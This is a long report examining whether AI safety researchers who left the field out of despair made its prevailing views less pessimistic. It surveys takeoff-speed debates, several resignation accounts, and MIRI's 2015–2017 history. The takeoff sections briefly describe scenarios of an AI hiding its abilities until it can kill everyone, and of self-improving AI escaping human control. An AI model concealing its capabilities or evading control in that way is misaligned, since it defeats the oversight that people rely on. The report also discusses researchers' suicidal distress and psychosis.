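# Burnout, exit and disengagement among pessimistic AI safety researchers

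## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems more capable than their builders. It is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy, forecasting and the prevention of misuse.

Some people who went into AI safety research to prevent a catastrophe have since left, cut their hours or stopped publishing, and have given despair or mental strain as a reason. A second, more speculative claim is that these departures made the field's average opinion less pessimistic, because the less pessimistic people stayed. People make this claim mostly on forums, where they argue simply that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 90% will conclude that alignment research is futile, and so will either never take it up or not stay.

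The opinion at issue is about how suddenly very powerful AI will arrive. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) recalled that a decade or two ago people commonly discussed a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes, an alignment researcher who still expects something close to that, wrote that the vast majority of today's safety researchers consider it somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. This is the impression of one participant who feels outnumbered. The exit claim is meant to explain part of the change he describes.

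### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and people who expect one often imagine a single system pulling ahead with little warning. A slow takeoff lasts years, with visible economic effects and warnings before the most dangerous systems exist.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed using economic growth to distinguish slow from fast takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the current rate, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be an extraordinary boom.

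The word "slow" has caused confusion ever since. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the test with the older scale in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on which slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, moderate takeoff months or years, and fast takeoff minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard", because newcomers confuse the shape of the curve with the date.

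The test also measures growth in the economy rather than in AI itself, a weakness that *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and grows steadily at tenfold a year, while everything else grows at 3%. Over three years, total output goes from 100 to 112, then 205, then about 1,100. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the end of year one, and the economy grows by only about a quarter in the four years before it. Christiano's test therefore counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's own growth was smooth.

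Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, long the main home of the fast-takeoff view. He expects world output to keep growing at about 5% a year, without an economic boom, until an AI that has hidden its abilities kills everyone more or less at once.

The two men disagree about what weaker systems will do before the dangerous ones arrive. Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions will come first but denies that they will matter much. He argues that some abilities are useful only when complete. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing, for example, has every reason to wait until it can hide all of it. He also expects regulation and slow institutions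 to keep middling systems from transforming the economy, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes months. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises one part of Yudkowsky's reply, that progress can look gradual in hindsight to someone who knows which metric to graph, but not at all gradual to people living through it.

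Both sides return to the example of chimpanzees. Chimp and human brains differ little, yet only humans build spacecraft, which suggests that a small change in design can produce a huge jump in ability. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness, whereas AI developers will push for usefulness at every step, so their progress should be smoother. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still produced a small modification that opened up many domains at once, so such modifications exist, and AI developers may hit on one before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

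### Why fast takeoff goes with pessimism

In this report, a pessimist is someone who thinks catastrophe is likely or that technical alignment work is unlikely to succeed in time. Belief in fast takeoff pushes people towards pessimism because a fast takeoff would remove the chance to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI published, contrasts this with ordinary science, where researchers can fail, find out why and try again for as long as they need. He thinks people could solve all the difficulties on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He despairs because they have to succeed on what he calls "the first critical try", with a system so powerful that failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

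In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would misbehave first, in ways people would survive. Researchers could study those failures, and governments would have some time to react. People who expect a slow takeoff are often more hopeful for this reason, but their hope also assumes that developers will fix the cause of a failure and not just patch the symptom and redeploy. A slow takeoff might also bring several powerful systems into competition, some of them misaligned, which could be harder to manage than one.

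A person's view of takeoff speed does not determine their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of control. Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, has put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In the same set of estimates, he gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He could have given either figure in answer to a survey question that left "p(doom)" undefined.

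Timelines, meaning estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, are a separate but related matter. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early start makes a gradual takeoff more likely, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. On Christiano's economic test, short timelines and slow takeoff are in tension. Someone who expects world output to double within the year 2032 and also expects a slow takeoff must expect the four-year doubling to start by 2028 at the latest.

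Byrnes's views show that someone can hold some of the three beliefs without the others. He expects a very sharp takeoff, in which a new kind of AI, closer in its workings to the human brain than today's language models are, goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. Yet his timelines in 2025 were "probably 5–25 years", because he doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence and thinks nobody has yet found the method that will. In an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira in early 2026, he gave his p(doom), with some reluctance, as 90%. He is still doing alignment research. The simple form of the exit claim concerns people above 90%, so he doesn't quite contradict it, but his case does show that someone can have a very high p(doom) and keep working on alignment.

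### Burnout and despair

People who describe leaving AI safety often mention burnout and hopelessness together, but the two should be distinguished. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, described burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three components are exhaustion, growing mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and a reduced sense of effectiveness at work. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition and applies the term only to working life. Under this definition, even severe dread of extinction is not burnout unless chronic stress at work produced it.

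Despair is both a mood and a judgement about the world that can be right or wrong. A month's rest may relieve exhaustion, but it isn't a reason to revise an estimate of how hard alignment is. Byrnes makes a similar distinction when he notes that "optimist" can mean someone who expects things to go well or someone with a can-do attitude. He recommends the attitude to everyone, whatever their forecast.

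Burnout and pessimism are hard to tell apart in practice, because two components of burnout, cynicism and a reduced sense of efficacy, sound a lot like pessimism. "This research is not going to work" may be a forecast that the speaker has thought through for years, or it may be the cynicism of someone worn out by a bad manager and short-term grants. A rough test is whether the person thinks the same of other people's research, and whether they thought so before they were tired. Few departing researchers have left a record good enough to answer either question.

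### Four kinds of departure

"Leaving" covers several different things, and they affect the field's apparent opinion differently.

| Kind | What the person does | Would a survey of the field still reach them? | Do colleagues still hear their view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Leaves AI safety work altogether | Probably not | Seldom |
| Disengagement | Stays in or near the field but cuts hours, drops research or ceases to publish | Perhaps | Less than before |
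| Redirection | Leaves technical research for other work on the same risk, such as advocacy or policy | Only if the survey covers that work | Often, through different channels |
| Silence | Keeps the view, and often the job, but stops arguing for it | Yes | No |

Redirection causes the most confusion. When a researcher gives up on alignment and campaigns for a halt to AI development, whether the field has "lost" them depends on whether it includes public advocacy. Beliefs about takeoff speed also bear on the choice to redirect. As Alexander explains the debate, the slower a takeoff someone expects, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more they should focus on building the capacity to steer governments and companies. By that logic, someone who expects a fast takeoff and loses faith in technical work has less to redirect to and more reason to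 exit. But MIRI later turned to policy despite expecting a fast takeoff, which is a reason not to rely on this logic.

Exit and silence can together shift a group's views. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Yudkowsky described a mailing list on which a small left-wing faction insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the remaining group moved substantially to the left. He compared this to cooling a gas by letting the fastest atoms escape a trap, which lowers the average energy of the rest. His main examples run in the opposite direction to the claim about AI safety. He suggested that when a prophecy fails, the doubters leave the cult first and the fanatics remain. In AI safety, the people with the most extreme forecasts would leave, and the group would grow milder.

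### The selection claim in testable form

A selection effect is a change in a group's average opinion that comes from who joins and who leaves. Conversion is the alternative, in which members change their minds. For departures by pessimists to have shifted the field away from fast takeoff, three things must all be true:

1. Pessimists left at a higher rate than other people in the field.
2. The leavers held fast-takeoff views more often than the people who stayed.
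3. The leavers were numerous or influential enough to move the field's average.

Organisational psychologists have a general theory of this kind. In Benjamin Schneider's version, as Jackson and Chung (2008) restate it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, organisations attract and hire similar people and lose those who don't fit, so their members become more alike. The evidence for this is moderate at best. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a university summary of the research, describes the resulting sameness as real but often modest. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, a re-examination of turnover data from 1983, found no relationship between similarity of personality and who left. These studies concern personality inside firms, not forecasts across a research field, so they offer little more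 than a reason for caution. The theory also suggests a rival explanation, which is that recruitment alone could have changed the field's opinion, without any pessimists leaving, if newcomers already expected a slow takeoff.

Testing whether pessimists left at a higher rate requires comparing them with optimists. One could take people whose p(doom) was on record at some date and check what share of each group had left a few years later. Personal accounts supply cases, some of them detailed, but we can't infer a rate from ten people who say they left in despair unless we also know how many equally despairing people stayed. Forum arguments show that some researchers think expecting doom is a reasonable ground for quitting and others do not. Surveys of strain measure how many people are struggling, not how many leave.

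The leavers' takeoff views are harder to establish, since people explaining why they quit rarely say how long they expect takeoff to last. A high p(doom) is a poor substitute, as Christiano's numbers show. The mix of views among the leavers also matters more than how many leave. If 40% of a field expects fast takeoff and 40% of its leavers do too, the field's share stays at 40% however many go. MIRI's history is useful here because the institute was so closely identified with one side of the takeoff debate.

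Judging whether the people who left changed the field's average opinion requires figures for the field's size, growth and opinions at several dates. Repeated surveys can show that the average moved, but researchers would have to follow the same individuals to show why, because the average can move in the same way whether people change their minds or are replaced by others with different views. Some people certainly changed their minds. Several readers of Christiano's 2018 essay said publicly that it had moved them towards a gradual takeoff, and at least one said it had moved him the other way. Nobody followed a panel of researchers from 2015 to 2022, so the remaining option is to use a simple population model to estimate how many exits the claim would need, and to allow for influence, which a headcount doesn't measure. For example, a widely read writer who stops posting may change what newcomers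 believe while still answering every survey the same way.

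## What people who left or cut back say about why

People who write publicly about leaving AI safety work rarely give a high p(doom) as their reason. They cite running out of money, feeling that they achieved nothing, or no longer trusting an employer. Several are frightened of what AI will do, but most of those kept working on the problem elsewhere. Hardly any mention how fast they expect takeoff to be.

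### Running out of money in Kagoshima

Richard Möhn tried to become an independent alignment researcher in Kagoshima, Japan, from 2016 to 2020. *I'm leaving AI alignment – you better stay* (2020) explains what went wrong. He posted it as rmoehn on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place.

Möhn's main explanation is money. Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, or about $45,000 in total, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for gaps between grants. His results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to keep funding him. He then applied to two funds that support this kind of work, and both turned him down. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire someone remotely, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. AI Safety Camp, a programme for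 new researchers, accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to support himself from March to May.

Each shortage made the others worse, because money buys time for study and research, which can produce the results and contacts that bring in more money. Möhn, who had a bachelor's degree in computer science from 2014 and lived far from anyone who could have vouched for him, could not catch up in nine months.

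Möhn also says that when he writes software he knows whether it works, whereas research always left him unsure that he was doing anything useful. He was doubting his own output, though this sounds a little like the pessimist's complaint. He thought more feedback would cure the doubt, and he told other people to carry on. He gives no probability of catastrophe and doesn't mention takeoff.

He planned to look for work in software or machine learning, and either give away part of his earnings or save until he could afford to work on existential risk directly. But a few months after quitting alignment research in 2020, he was helping others enter the field. He coordinated applications for the fifth AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021.

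### A way out of fear

In late 2022 a man who had been involved with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation with close ties to AI safety, published an essay for people who could no longer bear to think about AI doom. His own worst years were 2015 and 2016. He recalled that everything felt epic then, and even how CFAR handled garbage at its workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. At other times he despaired. He didn't know how to stop until he broke down, which he says took him as far as "a brush with severe depression and suicide".

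He explains what happened to him as a kind of addiction. Someone who can't face a painful feeling covers it by thinking hard about the end of the world, but the feeling comes back, and so do the thoughts. He says the body's fight-or-flight response keeps this going, and the person swings between frantic activity and collapse. As a test, he suggests that if your body is in a state of emergency but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing your situation accurately. His remedy is to pause whenever thoughts of AI come up and pay attention to the body for a few seconds, repeating this until the fear underneath becomes bearable.

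He writes that the arguments about AI risk might be perfectly correct and that there is a real problem to work on. But he thinks frightened people can't see the problem clearly and will make it worse by trying to solve it. He says they should get "sober" first, then return to help if they want to. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or a view on takeoff.

Many readers thanked him and many objected. One agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions but rejected the choice between staying drunk and getting sober. This reader argued that people can do good work while still coming to terms with their fear, and that people in that condition have probably done almost all the important work in history. Others said the description did not fit them at all and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

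Another reader gave a counterexample to the test. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours. Nothing you do in the next few minutes will decide whether you live, but you would be right to hurry. A defender of the essay replied that it was about pounding hearts, not urgency, and that panic would make you worse at opening the door. This reply defends the test only by narrowing it to the claim that panic is unhelpful, which few of the critics had denied.

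The essayist later narrowed his claim too. He said he had never meant that people must heal all their traumas before working on AI risk. He meant one particular pattern, and he still saw "basically no point" in someone working on AI risk until they had dissolved that pattern, or could at least notice it and stop it from steering them. The only evidence in the discussion for this strong claim was what people reported about themselves. One reader said that brooding over AI strategy had been a form of escapism, and that being able to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Another limited their involvement with existential risk to an amount they could sustain, and kept working with clients outside the field partly to stay grounded.

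The first of these readers had given up only the brooding. The second had cut back in order to last longer, though a count of hours would make this look like disengagement. The essayist never describes resigning from a research post, so we can learn little from his case about who left technical work. He does record that some people in these circles were already in serious distress over AI in 2015, seven years before despair became a common topic on the forum.

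### Nine years without feeling useful

Another essay, from 2026, is by someone who had spent about nine years at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that is a major funder of AI safety. The writer joined at 21, having idolised the organisation since high school, and gained a good deal of influence on the culture of an AI team of about 45 people.

The writer repeatedly seized on a plan to do the most valuable thing anyone could do and put all their effort into it. After six to eighteen months, they would realize that they could achieve only a small part of it and that the reasoning behind it had big holes. They would then spend two to four months hating themselves and searching desperately before settling on a new plan. Their projects included recruiting, forecasting when powerful AI would arrive, and funding research, and nothing they built lasted two years. At one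 low point they took a four-month leave of absence, which didn't resolve anything.

When one writer resigned, they first thought of a farewell message saying that they had failed for years to add value where everyone else had succeeded, and would probably fail at the next place too. Instead, they told colleagues that they believed in the team's work. A manager had asked for something like that because the departure would worry people, but the writer says they also meant it.

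The writer next took a job at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. Writing side by side with a co-author was far easier than writing alone, but the cycle continued. The essay ends with the writer once again unsure whether the latest project made sense.

The writer is pessimistic about AI. They think it has entered its "mid-game", that no plan comes close to matching the size of the challenge, and that the field may get only a couple more tries. They don't put a number on the risk or say how sudden takeoff will be, and they don't give their pessimism as a reason for leaving. Its effect seems less direct, because if the whole future is at stake and time is short, almost any project one person can finish will look too small. Pessimism might wear people down like this without ever persuading them that the work is futile. This writer changed employer but stayed in the field.

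### Leaving a company, staying with the problem

Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety research and programmes for product launches and for more speculative, long-term systems. He left in late 2024 and announced it in January 2025. Adler described himself as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He said that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long.

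Adler wrote that no company has solved alignment, and that the faster companies race, the less likely anyone is to solve it in time. Even a company that wants to be careful can't be, he argued, because others can cut corners and catch up, so they all speed up. His pessimism was conditional on the race continuing, in which case technical work would probably come too late. This reasoning favors slowing the race, and Adler called on the companies to be candid about the regulation that would be needed. He has continued to write about AI safety, outside any AI company. He gave no p(doom) in his announcement and did not discuss takeoff.

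Jan Leike gave disagreement with management as his reason for an earlier departure from OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the company's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 after what he described as a long dispute with the leadership over the company's core priorities, and went to Anthropic to continue the same research. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Such estimates are unusual, and the evidence is more often a list of names. But this one covers only departures from OpenAI, and someone who left the company could stay in alignment research, as Leike did.

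David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned in 2026 and then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His public call for safeguards suggests he thinks they could work.

Mrinank Sharma's case is harder to classify, because he did intend to stop working on AI safety. His last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. He had come to San Francisco two years earlier, after his doctorate, to contribute to AI safety. At Anthropic he studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, and helped build and deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* reported that he had warned of a "world in peril" and planned to write poetry, move back to the UK and "become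 invisible".

Sharma's full letter, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, is less clearly about despair over AI than the headline suggests. He says he had achieved what he wanted to at the company. He writes that the world is in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI and bioweapons are only two examples. He says he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He wanted to explore a poetry degree and do more coaching, facilitation and community building. He doesn't say that alignment can't work, and he gives no probability of catastrophe or opinion on takeoff.

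After the letter spread, he announced a period of silence but promised that readers would hear from him soon. Of the safety researchers described here, he is the closest to a full exit. His case also shows how a departure can make the field quieter without making it less pessimistic, since his letter doesn't show whether he was more pessimistic than the colleagues he left.

Sharma's was one of several resignations that week, and some of the others had nothing to do with fears of extinction. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years because of its advertising plans. CNN (2026) reported that she feared ChatGPT could manipulate people who had told it about their medical worries and relationship problems.

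In October 2026, *New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and their reasons were similarly varied. According to a summary in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. The newsletter's interpretation is that they had known about the dangers all along, and in some cases had joined because of them, but had since lost trust in the companies and the people running them.

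Distrust can extend beyond one employer. One person who broke with effective altruism, the movement that provides much of AI safety's funding and many of its recruits, complained that people in it were mostly after wealth and power and had encouraged a reckless race with China. The writer left the group chats, ended many friendships and reported feeling physically better. They said they didn't know the odds of AI turning on humanity but thought the risk wasn't negligible. They were angry at the people working on the problem, but said they had kept their hope alive.

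### The most alarmed person to leave

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation was the most widely read of 2026, had never worked in AI safety. He was a researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. In his resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives.

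He seems to have become frightened gradually. At first the job felt like any other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the end, when he looked at what the company expected from its next models, he thought he might be scared of them, or else of the generation after. According to 不懂经, he feared that humans would lose control of research. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and the direction, but he could see models taking over that part too.

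Of these accounts, Coxon's comes closest to expressing a view of takeoff. Self-improving AI is the usual mechanism in fast-takeoff scenarios, and he thought it might be one or two generations of models away. Strictly speaking, though, this is a worry about timelines and loss of control, and we can't tell from it whether he expected takeoff itself to last weeks or years.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, but he didn't dismiss the people trying to make AI safe. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That makes it easier to believe that he meant what he said, though it isn't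 evidence that he was right.

Even so, his departure doesn't support the selection claim, because a capabilities researcher who quits out of fear doesn't reduce the number of AI safety researchers and may become their ally.

The reaction inside Anthropic is more useful because it includes people with similar beliefs who stayed, which most of these stories lack. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, had put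 the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The two estimates aren't of quite the same thing, but they don't suggest that Hinton, who left, was more pessimistic than Hubinger, who stayed.

Many more people are alarmed about AI than resign over it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Signing doesn't mean that someone has a high p(doom), and many signatories presumably had a low one, but the letter gave worried employees an obvious way to act without quitting.

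### Giving up on alignment itself

Supporting the exit claim would require testimony from an alignment researcher who stopped because they concluded that the technical problem was too hard. None of the people above gives that reason. Adler comes closest when he doubts that anyone will find a solution in time, but he blames the race for that.

Yudkowsky has a well-known argument for making such a move. He thinks alignment will probably fail with the people and time available, and that humanity would do better to make some people much more intelligent first and let them try. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* discusses how anyone could do that before superintelligent AI arrives. In a well-coordinated world, one participant would prefer to use a weak superintelligence to help with whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer). In the actual world, this person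 thinks the best hope is to persuade whoever builds the first such system not to let it improve itself, and to give the best alignment researchers time to study it. Another participant prefers genetics, and calculates that existing human genetic variation would be enough to produce a person with a predicted IQ of about 1,700, though not safely in one step. IQ tests are meaningless at that level, so the number is best read as a claim that there is a lot of room for improvement.

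A researcher who acted on this argument would move into genetics or neuroscience, where a survey of alignment researchers would miss them. However, the discussion is about what people ought to do, and it describes no one who made the change. Former MIRI researchers, including Jessica Taylor, have also written about leaving, but their accounts are hard to separate from what was happening at the institute.

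### The cases side by side

Six of the accounts have enough detail to compare. The takeoff column shows what each person said when explaining the decision, and some may well have held views they didn't mention.

| Person and role | Stated cause | Risk view | Takeoff view | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Möhn, independent alignment researcher (2020) | No funding, few contacts, doubt about his own usefulness | None | None | Planned software work; helped run AI Safety Camp admissions |
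| Essayist involved with CFAR (2022, on 2015–16) | Fear that had become compulsive | A real problem; no figure | None | Writing for others in the same state |
| Staff member at Coefficient Giving (essay of 2026) | Feeling of never adding value | No plan matches the challenge; no figure | None | Risk assessment at METR |
| Mrinank Sharma, safety researcher at Anthropic (2026) | Integrity, pressure on values, a wish to do other work | World in peril from several crises; no figure | None | Silence, then perhaps poetry and coaching |
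| Steven Adler, safety lead at OpenAI (2024) | Alarm at the race between companies | "Pretty terrified"; no figure | None | Public writing on AI safety |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher at Anthropic (2026) | Fear of coming models, irresponsible companies | Companies are gambling with lives | Fears self-improving AI; gives no duration | Left the industry |

These six accounts are not a fair sample. Writing a public farewell takes energy and some belief that readers will care, so people who are exhausted or think that nothing matters any more are the least likely to write one, and the accounts probably understate hopelessness. One example of what goes unwritten comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The Korean article *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) relays a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that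 several staff had taken leave or gone to counselling because of psychological strain, according to four people familiar with the matter. Those sources blamed both the intense rounds of testing before each new model and the unexpectedly fast progress of the technology. Without accounts from the staff themselves, outsiders can't tell how much of the strain came from overwork and how much from dread.

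Some people who want to explain why they left can't. 不懂经 notes that AI companies have sometimes made departing employees choose between criticising them and keeping their vested shares. Sharma says that he described the pressures at Anthropic in more detail in two internal documents, but that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. This may be one reason his public letter focuses on poetry and integrity.

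Even frank explanations are reconstructions, and Möhn's changed as he edited his post. Two weeks after publishing it, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs before studying the basics of machine learning. In December he added that doing projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area. The two versions may both be right, but someone who read the post in March would have come away with a different reason for his failure than someone who read it in December. The farewell at Coefficient Giving gives stronger reason for caution. It was a sincere message about how good the team was, and it would have been the only record of that departure if the writer had not published the essay.

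Publicity also skews the available accounts of departures towards those that went viral, which come mostly from employees of a few large companies since 2023. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's in its first two days. He attributes Coxon's reach largely to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by then.

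That is the wrong period for testing the selection claim. If exits by pessimists moved opinion between 2015 and 2022, the relevant people had left before Leike, Adler, Sharma or Coxon resigned. Of the six people in the table, only Möhn reports giving up research in those years, and he did so mainly because he lacked money. The CFAR essayist and the Coefficient Giving writer also describe distress from that period, but the essayist doesn't report leaving a research job, and the writer stayed at the foundation until well after 2022.

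## One institute's record: MIRI from 2015 to 2024

MIRI is the obvious place to look for researchers who left because of pessimism. It was the centre of the fast-takeoff view, and during these years its leaders lost hope in their own research and explained why as it happened. Several former employees have also written about the period, and they disagree with their old managers, and sometimes with each other, about what happened.

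All of them wrote a lot about timelines but very little about how long takeoff would last. The history is therefore better evidence of who left and why than of what they thought about takeoff.

### Shorter timelines and the first secret projects

In May 2015 Nate Soares took over as MIRI's executive director. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the institute for three years, left for a research job at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In *MIRI's New Executive Director*, Krakovna (2015) wished them both well and gave no reason for the move.

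MIRI's main research programme at the time, agent foundations, used mathematics to study how a reasoner should think and decide when it is a small part of the world it is reasoning about. The researchers published much of this work.

By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as part of the evidence. Within a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. MIRI's staff concluded that AI needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs to rival humans in other areas than they had supposed.

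The change in the forecast was modest. MIRI's researchers disagreed, and their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But the change affected how they worked. MIRI began a set of exploratory projects and planned to keep them private until at least late 2017, partly in case the results helped someone build AGI sooner. Soares expected fewer new public results. He scored progress in each research area from 1 to 5, and he had given the area that included uncertainty about mathematical facts a 5 for both 2015 and 2016. He predicted a 2 for 2017.

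### Jessica Taylor's account

After a master's degree at Stanford, Jessica Taylor turned down a better-paid job at Google to join MIRI in 2015. She left in 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she says that the work was fun for a time and that she did some of her best research there. Then, she recalls, shortening timelines changed how people treated each other. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were doing, because anyone on a secret project would then have to admit it. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

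Taylor doubted that AGI was close. She says people tried hard to convince her both that it was close and that talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, endangered the world. She wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, but people discouraged her because they thought serious public discussion of the question would make it come sooner. Someone in the wider community told her that doubting short timelines meant claiming better judgement than Yudkowsky's. She later added that Yudkowsky would object to that way of arguing.

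In October 2017, after leaving MIRI, Taylor had a psychotic break. She writes that it involved psychedelic drugs, which she had taken while trying to fix several mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression. While she was ill, she believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She connects this belief with having worked for more than a year among people who encouraged her to think a blog post might help destroy the world. She says she isn't sad that she chose MIRI and has no reason to think Google or a university would have been better for her.

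A colleague who had worked at MIRI over almost the same period replied to Taylor's claims under the forum name orthonormal. Orthonormal confirmed that Yudkowsky and Soares had moved sharply towards shorter timelines and had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others, but did not find this sinister, since leaders who sincerely believe a deadline is near will want the whole team to take it seriously. Orthonormal also agreed that MIRI had become more secretive, but remembered the main worry as the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, and could not recall any ban on knowing roughly what a colleague was working on. Taylor had written that people around her grew distant from old friends and family, but orthonormal had stayed close to family and kept up with friends from social dancing.

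Soares also replied. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, and that orthonormal's recollections more or less matched his own. But he felt Taylor had misunderstood some of their conversations, and said such misunderstandings had happened regularly before she left. For example, when he talked about what "we" must do to get through the arrival of AGI safely, he had meant humanity, and he suspected she had heard "MIRI".

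Orthonormal also made the most direct statement by any insider that burnout drove people out in these years. Orthonormal argued that MIRI and CFAR had harmed their staff unintentionally, since "people burned out and left quickly and with high frequency", which no sensible organisation would have planned. But orthonormal gave no numbers, and singled out CFAR, which was not an alignment research group, for its turnover. Orthonormal didn't say what the people who burned out believed about AI.

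### The dispute over the cause

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a different explanation of Taylor's illness in a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He linked it, and several other cases of psychosis from around 2017, to a circle around a former head of MIRI. According to Alexander, this man told people that the institute was corrupt and encouraged them to take psychedelics. Alexander acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some points. After speaking to the man, who disputed the account, Alexander added a note that softened it. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related cases in one part of the community, and that the man may not have been central to that part. Alexander still suspected that he had unwittingly come up with some of the ideas involved, and the man still denied it.

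Many readers seem to have found Alexander persuasive. Taylor reported that her essay's score on the forum fell from above 200 to 61 after his comment, which reached 382. She answered him at length in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). (An infohazard is information that can do harm simply because people know it.) She wrote that before she talked much with the man Alexander blamed, she had been taking psychedelics and had already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully. Talking to him about it had been a relief. She attributed only a small part of her illness to his influence. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more, but she thought the situation mattered so much that it made little sense to divide blame among individuals.

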